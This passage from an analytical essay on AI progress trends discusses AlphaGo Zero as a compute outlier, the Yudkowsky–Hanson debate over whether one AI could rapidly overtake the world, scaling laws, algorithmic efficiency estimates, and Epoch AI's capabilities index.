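The central estimate hardly moved, but the upper end of the interval fell from 1.6 to 0.6, or from 40-fold to fourfold growth per year. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, rose from two thirds to more than nine tenths. The intervals come from a bootstrap, which refits the line to a thousand random samples drawn with repetition from the list of systems. With only seven systems, each one is missing from about a third of the samples. The fitted slope can therefore vary widely, depending on whether a sample includes the AlphaGo systems and which later systems it includes to balance them.

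Dropping two systems raised the number of records from seven to nine, so four other systems must have missed the list only because the AlphaGo systems had already used more compute. In this data, no system overtook AlphaGo Zero until August 2021, almost four years after its announcement. Lyzhov estimates that GPT-3 overtook it in 2020, but such estimates are only accurate to within a factor of about two. The nine remaining systems lie close to a straight line. AlphaGo Zero was far above that line, so in terms of compute it appears to have arrived early, and the record then stalled until the rest of the field caught up.

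The AlphaGo systems still belong in the data because DeepMind did use that much computing power, and removing awkward points makes a trend line fit better without making it more accurate. But the conclusion depends heavily on these two programs from one company, since the data can rule out 40-fold growth per year only when they are excluded.

### Looking only at headline results

Leverage gives an outlier too much influence once it is in the data, and the way results are selected can also make outliers more likely to be included. OpenAI chose results that were relatively well known and had used a lot of compute for their time. Sevilla and colleagues mostly included systems that had more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in the state of the art, or use in a notable setting. They warn that outliers are likely to dominate a trend in records, and that such a trend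 reflects expensive attempts to push the state of the art more than the general growth of compute.

The same bias affects anyone who starts from the news. Suppose that twenty fields all progress at constant rates, and that each has a 2% chance per year of producing a result that looks like a six-year jump. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. About one year in three will therefore bring a sensational result even though no field has changed its rate, and people will discuss the field that had the jump and ignore the others. Constantin's method of going through a range of fields and reporting the flat ones too partly protects against this. People asked what AlphaGo Zero meant for AI because it was spectacular, and anyone counting it as evidence needs to take that into account.

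### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about whether a single AI system could improve so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world, which they call "foom". Hanson thought this unlikely because a capable AI would need much accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts from many companies. A few days after DeepMind's announcement, Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) that the result supported his side. His argument has four premises and then generalises from Go to AI as a whole.

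DeepMind's own tests of different networks support one premise, that a simple design beat more complicated ones. Yudkowsky's older example of the power of design was the human brain, which he thinks improved on the chimpanzee's in a way that mattered a lot. Hanson had attributed the difference to a one-time gain from being able to accumulate culture. A commenter on the essay, Peter McCluskey, sided with Hanson and cited Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. According to McCluskey's summary, three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of IQ-like tests and do better only at learning from others.

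Yudkowsky also argued that human knowledge had turned out to be dispensable, because AlphaGo Zero played better without using any of the understanding of Go that people had built up over centuries. But a program can learn Go without teachers because the rules determine who won every game. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system in this sense, but replied that humans had still needed centuries to learn it. Another commenter answered that most human knowledge comes from other humans. Someone who has never been to China can learn about it only from what others say or write, and the commenter argued that the same would be true of a general AI.

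Attempts to measure how efficiently AlphaGo Zero learned don't settle this. One commenter estimated that humanity had played about five trillion games of Go, a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero's five million. The same commenter estimated that a keen player plays about 44,000 games in a lifetime, so AlphaGo Zero needed more than a hundred times as many games as one person. Other commenters objected to counting games at all, because strong players learn much of what they know from set problems and analysing positions.

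The third premise is that one laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else, which shouldn't happen if progress depends on a market of suppliers. DeepMind did lead in October 2017, but it relied on components from elsewhere, such as the residual network and Google's processors. Its lead was also brief, since Facebook had an open version of the method by 2019.

Finally, Yudkowsky pointed to the speed of the gain. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any program redesigning itself. The rating record supports him here, but most of the rise came before AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero provided evidence that human games were unnecessary for training, but added little evidence of speed beyond what AlphaGo Master had already shown.

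Yudkowsky argued that if general AI were going to arrive slowly, one domain at a time and with help from a large market, then progress in narrow AI shouldn't look like AlphaGo's either. He did not claim that AlphaGo was a general AI or that he had foreseen it, and he wrote that he would have lost money betting against the speed of its gains. The form of his argument is legitimate, because evidence favours whichever view made it less surprising, even when neither predicted it. How much AlphaGo Zero favours Yudkowsky's view depends on how surprising it was on Hanson's.

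### Hanson's reply and the pattern of results

Hanson was hardly surprised. He replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat humans at particular tasks, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression. He saw AlphaGo Zero as a new tool of this kind and expected more of them. But programmers solve most real problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and their main difficulty is usually managing the complexity. He thought a general AI would also need many parts, so the team that found the next tool, or even the last one, would not overtake the world. He added that neither view could easily be proven wrong.

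The two therefore disagree less about AlphaGo Zero than about whether a few simple tools will be enough for most tasks in the economy. A system that plays one game is poor evidence on that question. As Hanson said, the complexity of systems that do many things well would be better evidence, and in 2017 the only such system was the human brain.

Some readers thought Hanson was treating real evidence as worthless. One of them counted AlphaGo Zero as a third or fourth data point, after image recognition and Atari games, where the same kind of neural network had replaced specialised methods. A commenter on Hanson's side compared the situation to terrorism. A large attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but every quiet day is a little evidence that they aren't, so the whole record may leave the estimate unchanged.

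How strongly breakthroughs like AlphaGo Zero support the fast view depends on how often they occur. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of one in any year is 40% on the fast view and 10% on the slow view. A year with a breakthrough then multiplies the odds in favour of the fast view by 4, and a year without one multiplies them by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. One breakthrough in four years barely changes the odds, multiplying them by 4 × (2/3)³ ≈ 1.2, while two multiply them by about 7. So Hanson's side is right that an isolated success is weak evidence, but the reader who saw a pattern is right if the successes are frequent and separate.

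It is debatable whether the advances in image recognition, Atari and Go were separate. All three came through deep neural networks, so they could be applications of one new tool, which is how Hanson would presumably count them. Another reader, who found Hanson more convincing but was unsure, suggested that if AI systems kept becoming more capable over a long period without becoming more complex, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky. If the easy applications ran out and further progress required more subsystems and special cases, as in ordinary software, that would favour Hanson.

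Daniel Kokotajlo later argued, in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, that OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 continued the pattern. They used a simple, standard design and a lot of computing power, and they beat many specialised programs without task-specific training. OpenAI then got a substantially better model mainly by building a bigger one. These models are better evidence than AlphaGo Zero because they handle many kinds of task, which is the ability in dispute. They count against Hanson's expectation that broad ability requires a complicated assembly of parts. They give less support to the idea of one project overtaking the world, because Kokotajlo himself estimated that GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of everyone else, and it was not the state of the art on many individual tasks.

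### An easy task or a fast field?

When AI masters a task earlier than expected, the task may have been easier than people thought, or the field may be moving faster than they thought. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, made this point in October 2017 in response to a different essay by Yudkowsky, about experts who were confident that general AI was far off. Mowshowitz agreed with much of that essay but defended the experts against the charge that they had no model of the future. He argued that, on several reasonable models, we learn more from a new success about the difficulty of the problem than about the speed of machine learning. The victories in Go and two-player poker suggest that contests with clear rules, compact positions and an enormous number of possible continuations are easier than they looked, so perhaps forecasts of general AI should move only a little.

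A reader objected that this defence works against every possible achievement. If each success only proves that the task was easy, no success can move the forecast date earlier, and the forecast is unfalsifiable. If failures can still move the date later, the forecaster is breaking a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence, which requires today's estimate to equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, weighted by their probability. A forecaster who would move the date later after a failure must therefore move it earlier after a success.

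Both sides can be right, depending on the number of successes. Say that a task of difficulty D takes D/s years in a field that moves at speed s. A forecaster expects ten years, and the task takes two and a half, so the estimate of D/s was four times too high. Difficulty and speed have to share the correction. If the forecaster's uncertainty about the logarithm of each follows a bell curve, with standard deviations σ_D for difficulty and σ_s for speed, then after n such surprises on unrelated tasks the share that goes to speed is

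nσ_s² / (nσ_s² + σ_D²).

Suppose the forecaster is three times as unsure about difficulty as about speed. After one surprise, as in Mowshowitz's case, the share is 1/10, and the estimate of the field's speed rises by only about 15%. After four surprises of the same size it rises by about 50%, and after nine it doubles, because the forecaster is less and less likely to have overestimated every task by chance. The forecast is falsifiable as long as the forecaster states the two uncertainties beforehand and counts late results the same way as early ones. The objection is fair only against someone who declares each task easy after the event. Mowshowitz himself said that people should perhaps not change their estimates much, which is compatible with many small changes adding up.

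The formula assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Go, chess and poker all have clear rules and a definite winner, so a run of victories in such games mainly shows that games of that type are easy. The rapid improvement on language tests from 2018 on is harder to dismiss this way, because understanding a passage of text involves neither clear rules nor a definite winner.

### What AlphaGo Zero changed

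AlphaGo Zero changed little for Go itself, because AlphaGo Master was already far ahead of the earlier trend. But the early-arrival hypothesis implies that no program would have surpassed AlphaGo Zero until the old trend caught up, in early 2024 at the 2006–2011 rate or about 2035 at the average rate of 2006–2015. Without later ratings on the same scale, this prediction remains untested, and it is unclear whether the trend shifted in level or changed in slope.

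AlphaGo Zero's result affects only the entry for Go in Constantin's list of seven, and the AlphaGo paper of 2016 had already justified changing that entry. Constantin therefore had good reason to revise her view of Go by October 2017. AlphaGo Zero gave her no reason to revise the other six entries, because it has no bearing on whether performance in areas such as chess or question answering had been improving steadily.

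People most wanted to use the result as evidence of progress in generality, but that was where it offered the least evidence at the time. Mowshowitz, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, asked which other games the method could master and thought it should work for chess almost unchanged. A commenter called gjm doubted that it could beat conventional programs on equal hardware, because in chess you can already tell much about who is ahead by counting the pieces. Within two months, AlphaZero beat Stockfish. gjm then calculated that AlphaZero's processors could do roughly 5,000 times as many operations per second as Stockfish's, an advantage that might be worth about 240 Elo points to a conventional program. AlphaZero's lead was only about 100. The match therefore did not refute gjm's doubt about equal hardware, but it showed that one method could learn both Go and chess to a very high level from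 their rules alone.

That is generality within a narrow family of games, all with complete information and a clear winner. In 2017 there was also no series of earlier scores for generality like those for chess and Go, so there was no trend line to show how many years of earlier progress a jump equaled. Without one, Yudkowsky and Hanson could agree on every fact about AlphaGo Zero and still draw opposite conclusions about general AI.

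## Performance measured against computing power

AI performance improves over time because people build faster computers, write better programs and collect more data. Anyone who knows how performance depends on one of these inputs, and how fast that input grows, can calculate the slope of the trend line for performance over time instead of only estimating it from past results. Of the three inputs, computing power (compute) has the best records.

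### Why exponential growth can produce a straight line

Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute C adds the same number of points, k, to a program's score P, and that compute grows by a factor of 10^g each year. Then

P = a + k log₁₀ C and C = C₀ × 10^(gt),

so P = (a + k log₁₀ C₀) + kg × t.

Each k-point gain in the score takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Because compute grows exponentially, by a factor of 10^g a year, these tenfold increases come at regular intervals, and the score rises linearly by kg points a year.

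Game programs show why performance might grow with the logarithm of compute. If each player has ten possible moves per turn, a program that looks four moves ahead has to consider 10,000 positions, and one that looks six moves ahead has to consider a million. Looking one move further ahead therefore takes ten times as much compute. If each extra move also adds about the same number of Elo points, the program's rating rises by about the same amount every time its compute is multiplied by ten.

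### Chess, Go and three practical applications

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) estimates these quantities in five fields. Its chess data cover programs from 1957 to 2019.

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Growth of compute per year | R² | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 38% | 0.88 | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 95% | 0.49 | 104 |
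| US temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 51% | 0.94 | 22 |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | 6.7 points out of 100 | 145% | 0.87 | 5 |
| Finding oil (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 70% | 0.85 | 33 |

The evidence for the last two rows is weak. The protein result is based on five programs, because almost no other entrants in the field's competition reported their compute. BP's figure is adjusted to remove a downward trend, which occurs because companies take the easiest oil first. BP's compute also rose very steadily, so its effect is hard to separate from that trend.

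The derivation works well for chess and weather forecasting. Compute in chess grew by a factor of 10^0.14 a year, which predicts an annual gain of 0.14 × 242 ≈ 34 Elo points, and the actual average was 37.6. For weather, the same calculation predicts a 2.7°F drop in the three-day forecast error between 1972 and 2017. The error fell by 2.8°F, from 5.8°F to 3.0°F.

Constantin remarked in October 2017 that benchmark performance is usually linear in processing power. By these estimates, returns in chess diminish, both in Elo and on Felten's ExpElo scale, which turns a steady rise in Elo into exponential growth. For ExpElo to be linear in compute, each tenfold increase in compute would have to add 400 Elo points. The estimated gain is 242 points, which multiplies ExpElo by about four.

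### How much of the improvement comes from compute

Thompson and colleagues conclude that compute explains 49 to 94% of the improvement in these fields. These percentages are R² values, which don't show how much of the improvement compute caused. Chess software, for example, improved in the same years that hardware got faster, so a regression on compute alone will attribute much of the software's contribution to the hardware.

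A stricter test compares changes in compute with changes in performance, so that two series can't match merely because both rise. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of only 93 Elo points in chess, with an R² of 0.03. The relationship was stronger in Go, at 209 points and an R² of 0.24. Thompson and colleagues point out that the test is demanding, because programmers may need time to exploit a new machine. They rely instead on engineers' experiments. The US weather service, for instance, lets a forecast run for longer than usual to see how much it improves.

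Such experiments support a figure near 200 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute for games. The Deep Blue team, whose machine beat Garry Kasparov, expected 200 points from a tenfold faster computer, and AlphaGo gained about 190 per tenfold increase when DeepMind moved it from 8 graphics processors to 176. At 200 points, growth in compute accounts for 28 of the 37.6 points gained per year in chess, or about three quarters.

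Even that may be too high. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 report by Katja Grace, which found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware in several fields, including chess and Go. On those figures, hardware contributed between half and two thirds of the total. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a study according to which a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC, whereas Deep Blue needed a supercomputer. Compute is probably the largest single cause of the linear improvement in chess, but better algorithms also contributed substantially.

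### Scaling laws

In historical records, the effect of compute is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changed. Scaling laws come from experiments that largely avoid this problem, because researchers train a series of networks by the same method and vary only their size and the amount of data.

For language models the measure is the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the word or word fragment that actually comes next in a text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

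L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of word fragments in the training data. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results. Training takes about C = 6ND operations. Choosing the best N and D for each C gives

L − E = K × C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α + β).

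This is a power law with a small exponent, γ. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a γ of 0.093 from its own experiments and 0.154 for Hoffmann's. Ten times as much compute therefore removes only 19% of the reducible loss, L − E, or 30% with the larger exponent.

If compute grows by a factor of 10^g a year, then

log₁₀(L − E) = constant − γg × t.

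The logarithm of the reducible loss falls in a straight line. The loss itself must eventually level off at E, but so slowly that its plot looks almost straight for years. With an exponent of 0.093, the first tenfold increase in compute removes 19% of the original reducible loss, and the second removes 16%. Few historical records are precise enough to show such a slight bend.

A scaling law predicts the loss, though, not the score on any particular test. A small drop in loss may make no difference to one test and a large difference to another. The law can also fail outside the range of the experiments it was based on. In an influential 2020 version, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use extra compute mainly for larger networks. Hoffmann's group found that developers should increase network size and data in equal proportion. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers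 traced the error partly to the small networks in the 2020 experiments. Ho and colleagues calculate that following the corrected law reduces the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models.

### How fast training compute has grown

OpenAI later extended its data back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, before the 3.4-month doubling began. Sevilla and colleagues, with a larger collection of systems, found the same break but slower growth after it:

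| Period and systems | Number | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all | 19 | 21 months (17 to 29) | 1.5-fold |
| 2010–2022, all but the very largest | 72 | 6 months (4 to 9) | 4.3-fold |
| Late 2015–2022, the very largest | 16 | 10 months (8 to 17) | 2.3-fold |

OpenAI aimed only to get its compute estimates from before 2012 right to within a factor of ten. But compute grew about ten-billion-fold over the earlier period, so errors of that size hardly affect the estimated growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues also found nearly the same growth rates when they moved the break between the two periods to 2012.

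The largest systems form a separate group that began with AlphaGo and used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems at the time. Sevilla and colleagues chose the group's members by eye and justified the choice afterwards, and they warn that its slower growth may be noise. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, later estimated that compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, doubling about every six months. Gundlach and colleagues still use this 2024 figure.

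### Did progress become three times as fast?

Performance improves at a rate of k × g, where k is the gain from each doubling of compute and g is the rate of doubling. Around 2010, g rose more than threefold. If k had stayed the same, the rate of improvement should have risen by the same factor. On tasks where it didn't, either k fell or the task never received the extra compute.

Progress in image recognition sped up by at least as much as the growth in compute predicts. On ImageNet, log error improved about 4.5 times as fast after deep learning arrived as in the only year on record before it. By OpenAI's estimates, the compute used to train a leading image network grew about twentyfold between AlexNet in 2012 and ResNet in 2015. That is 2.7-fold a year, which predicts progress two and a half times as fast as before. Better network designs could explain the rest of the speedup, but so could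 an error in the earlier rate.

The returns also depend on the task. In the same competition, localization improved only a third as fast as classification, although the teams had the same photographs and generation of hardware. A value of k therefore applies only to a particular task and measure, and the gain in one field can't be used to predict the gain in another.

Researchers were late to apply the extra compute to language tasks. Word2Vec, a 2013 method that represents each word as a list of numbers, needed less than a tenth of the compute that AlexNet had used a year earlier. According to Sevilla and colleagues, the size of language models jumped between 2016 and 2018 and then doubled every four to eight months, whereas models across all fields had taken 18 to 24 months to double. Scores on language tests began to rise quickly at that time. Constantin's flat trend in question answering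 ended before this, so it is weak evidence that language tasks gained little from compute. It mostly shows how neural networks performed when researchers trained them with little compute.

Chess didn't receive much extra compute either, at least during play. Thompson and colleagues count the positions a program examines per second in a game, not the operations used to train it, and find that this number grew by 38% a year, close to the rate of Moore's law. Conventional engines had no large neural networks to train, so there was no reason for chess to speed up after the 2010 break.

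The simple formula relating performance to compute does not hold for Go. The AlphaGo versions gained 2,041 Elo points in two years. At 246 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gain would require about 200 million times as much compute during play, but the later versions used less than the early ones. DeepMind had moved most of the computation from play to training. A regression on the hardware used in play doesn't account for this shift, which is one reason compute explains only half of the variation in Go performance.

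Progress on recognizing handwritten digits slowed while compute was growing fastest, but that test was probably close to saturation. The strong version of the claim requires a task that received the extra compute, had room to improve and still improved at its old rate. None of these fields clearly provides one.

### Reaching the same score with less compute

Better algorithms also change the slope, because they let a program reach the same score with fewer operations. Researchers call this growth in effective compute, which doubles when a new method needs half as much compute for the same result. If algorithms multiply effective compute by 10^e a year, the slope becomes k(g + e).

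Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, counted the operations that image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 needed in training to reach the same accuracy on ImageNet. They trained the models mostly with public code and set the target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the level of their own copy of AlexNet. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and used half as many operations per pass. Efficiency had thus doubled every 16 months, while hardware improved about 11-fold under Moore's law over the same period.

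The figure of 44 depends on details of the training. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the improvement would have been thirtyfold. Changing how quickly the networks adjusted their weights often altered the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. On the other hand, the calculation begins with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown think the first system to reach a new level often represents the larger gain. They found a similar rate at a higher level of accuracy, with efficiency doubling every 17 months. In translation, the transformer needed 61 times less compute than a neural system from three years earlier.

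These results count against the doubt Constantin expressed in October 2017 that, after accounting for computing power, algorithms had improved much since backpropagation. Ho and colleagues also describe a small experiment on a digit-reading network from 1989, which is almost as old as backpropagation. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network at its original size, trained it with modern methods and reduced its errors by 60%.

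Including algorithmic progress doesn't change the predicted speed-up much. If algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware before 2010, as in Grace's report, and algorithmic efficiency has doubled every 16 months since, then effective compute has grown 2.5 to 3.4 times as fast since 2010 as it did before.

Ho and colleagues extended the method to language. They collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the scaling law in which each weight and each piece of data becomes more effective by a constant percentage every year. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly five to fourteen months. From 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved performance about as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Compute itself grew about a million-fold, so it contributed more. In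 a separate calculation, they averaged each factor's effect over the different orders in which the factors could be added, and attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to larger networks and more data.

Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the rate of algorithmic progress by comparing the models before and after various cutoff years. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but only the difference around the start of 2017 was large. They see no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and add that a smaller one could easily go undetected in their data. Since nearly all the models are neural networks, the study can't show whether algorithms improved faster after deep learning arrived.

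### Gains that exist only at large scale

A 22,000-fold gain suggests that someone with a small computer in 2023 could have matched the result of a huge computation in 2014. Ho and colleagues did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain between any two models in their data. They warned that some improvements may help large models much more than small ones.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by taking a small modern transformer and removing improvements one at a time. Most gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but the combined improvements gave only a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time and was the standard design before the transformer. The total stays below 100-fold even after including generous estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of dividing text into pieces, and networks that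 use only some of their weights at a time.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, but for a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. The loss of the transformer falls along a steeper power law, with exponent γ₂ instead of γ₁. If an LSTM uses compute C, a transformer needs only C/f to match it, where

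f is proportional to C^(1 − γ₁/γ₂).

The advantage f grows whenever compute grows, even if nobody invents anything. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023 gave the following estimates:

| Change | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| Dividing compute between size and data by the law of 2022 instead of 2020 | 3.7-fold |
| All the improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6-fold |
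| Total | 3,360-fold |

The two changes whose benefit depends on scale account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. At 10^16 operations, about a millionth of the 2023 level, the whole decade of progress may have amounted to only a factor of 20.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline model. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, a series of increasingly large transformers gains 63% in efficiency each year relative to an LSTM. The same series is always twice as efficient as a plain transformer, so its annual gain against that baseline is zero.

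Their largest networks had under 30 million weights, so the 352-fold gain is a long extrapolation, and an error in the LSTM's exponent would change it greatly. Researchers have also worked far harder on scaling transformers than LSTMs, and better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. The direct evidence, a rise from 7.9 to 29, makes it likely that the transformer's advantage grows with scale but doesn't establish by how much.

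Other researchers dispute different parts of the total. Whitfill (2025), whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, argues that the figure of 22,000 may be about ten times too high because newer models tend to be larger, making the effects of date and size hard to separate. Sanderson and colleagues (2025) put the transformer's advantage at 20 to 50 times for budgets of around 10^19 operations, which is consistent with an advantage that grows with scale. Data may matter more than either side has measured. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it and acknowledge that new datasets could have a larger effect, citing Patel and Han's September 2026 piece, *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data*. The Gundlach study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models, which produce long intermediate reasoning before they answer. It cites an estimate that the change to such models had the same effect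 as another tenfold increase in training compute.

### How long a line can stay straight

These results support Constantin's suggestion that deep learning mattered because it let programs keep improving with more computing power, which older methods had partly stopped doing. Speech recognition stalled before 2011 even though computers were getting faster, and Go programs gained only 38 Elo points a year from 2011 to 2015, when the usual growth in computing power would predict about 70. Deep learning could therefore have made a difference even where progress stayed linear, because progress might have slowed without it.

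Deep learning also changed the source of the extra compute. Before 2010, most of it came from cheaper hardware. In chess, the cost of the leading systems fell after Deep Blue's 1997 match with Kasparov, while ratings kept rising. OpenAI attributed the faster growth in compute after 2012 mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that experiments would soon become unaffordable if their compute kept growing at the rate OpenAI had measured. At the time, the hardware for the largest training runs cost several million dollars, and the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. If compute doubles every 3.4 months and the price of a given amount of compute halves every two years, spending has to grow eightfold a year. At that rate, the hardware cost of a single training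 run would have risen from five million dollars to the world's entire annual hardware budget by about 2024. Compute growth of 4.1-fold a year is easier to sustain, but it still requires spending to nearly triple annually.

If spending stopped growing and hardware kept improving at the same rate, compute would grow by about 40% a year. If algorithms also kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, regardless of budget, the logarithm of effective compute would grow a little more than half as fast as before. If most algorithmic gains appear only as budgets grow, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, it would grow about a third as fast. Performance that rises with this logarithm would slow down by the same proportion.

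## Indices that combine many benchmarks, 2022 to 2026

Since about 2018, much of the extra computing power has gone into language models. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, tend to saturate within one to three years, so a single benchmark such as GLUE can't show how steadily these models have improved. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model.

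### How the index turns test scores into one number

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise as capability approaches the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The formula is nearly the same as Elo's, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. The main difference is the slope, which Elo doesn't need because it assumes a given lead in points produces the same expected score against every opponent.

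The function σ is S-shaped, so steady progress in capability produces an S-shaped curve on each benchmark. Suppose that capability rises by 10 points a year, and that two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160 and a slope of 0.2:

| Year | Capability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 130 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 140 | 50% | 1.8% |
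| 3 | 150 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 160 | 98% | 50% |
| 5 | 170 | 99.8% | 88% |

On the easier benchmark alone, progress appears to take off after year 1 and stall after year 3. The harder benchmark shows the same curve two years later. Scores from models that took both tests make it possible to compare a model from year 0 with one from year 5, even though neither test gives much information about both models.

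Only the scores are known, so Ho and colleagues estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared error between predicted and actual scores. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations, and left out models with three or fewer scores. The capabilities of the best models rose almost linearly over time, by 0.55 units a year, though the size of a unit depends on the choice of σ. The method did not assume this linear trend, because it uses neither release dates nor training compute.

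The formula does not determine a unique scale, because the predicted scores stay the same if the same number is added to every capability and difficulty, or if these are all doubled and the slopes halved. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. These two models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit is about 24 ECI points and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points. Zero on the ECI scale is arbitrary, so GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

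This rate is consistent with the previous section's account of computing power. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, by about 9 ECI points per tenfold increase. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, that gives between 5 and 6 points a year. Ho and colleagues attribute about 7 more to better algorithms, for a total of close to 13. They calculated the contribution of algorithms as the part that compute didn't explain, so the agreement is not an independent check. It is also imprecise, because estimates from the three Llama families range from a 4-fold to a 20-fold yearly reduction in the compute that better algorithms need to reach a given capability.

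### A bend in April 2024

Epoch AI first looked for a change in the rate of improvement among models released from December 2021 to December 2025. Seventeen of these models had set a record on the index. Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates for a single change in slope, fitted two connected lines for each, and chose April 8, 2024, which gave the smallest squared error. Record scores rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

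Epoch tested how firm this result was by refitting the lines to random samples of the data. The 90% intervals were 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier rate and 13 to 18 for the later one, and the date of the bend ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch also compared them on AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. The same method, applied to METR's measurements of task length, showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

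Ho and colleagues had already found a 1.95-fold acceleration in April 2024 with a similar method, just short of the twofold increase they had set as the threshold. To test how often the method gives false alarms, they generated artificial scores for models that improve at a constant rate. The method still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6.

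Epoch's two lines had to meet at the bend. In the notation used earlier, this sets the level shift c to zero, so the method has to treat any sudden jump as part of a faster rate. The records around the bend show why this matters:

| Date | Record holder | ECI | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 8, 2021 | Gopher | 104.0 | 82 to 110 |
| December 13, 2021 | GLaM | 109.0 | 89 to 116 |
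| January 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 110.0 | 94 to 127 |
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | 104 to 122 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 115 to 133 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.6 | 118 to 131 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.3 | 117 to 130 |
| May 13, 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.3 | 118 to 131 |
| May 24, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 | 125 to 134 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.4 | 131 to 138 |

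The rate of 8.3 points a year averages very different periods. The first four records rose by 14.6 points in a little over three months, mostly because the data happen to begin there. Gopher's record lasted five days. The record then rose 7 points in a year, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and barely moved for the next 13 months. Part of the acceleration in 2024 is therefore a recovery from a slow year. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, but reports that leaving them out doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

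The date when the acceleration began is less certain. In Epoch's later data, the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 127.2 and a late September version scores 132.7. The earlier data probably dated the September version to May, which would make the acceleration seem to start earlier than it did.

### Eight curves on four measures

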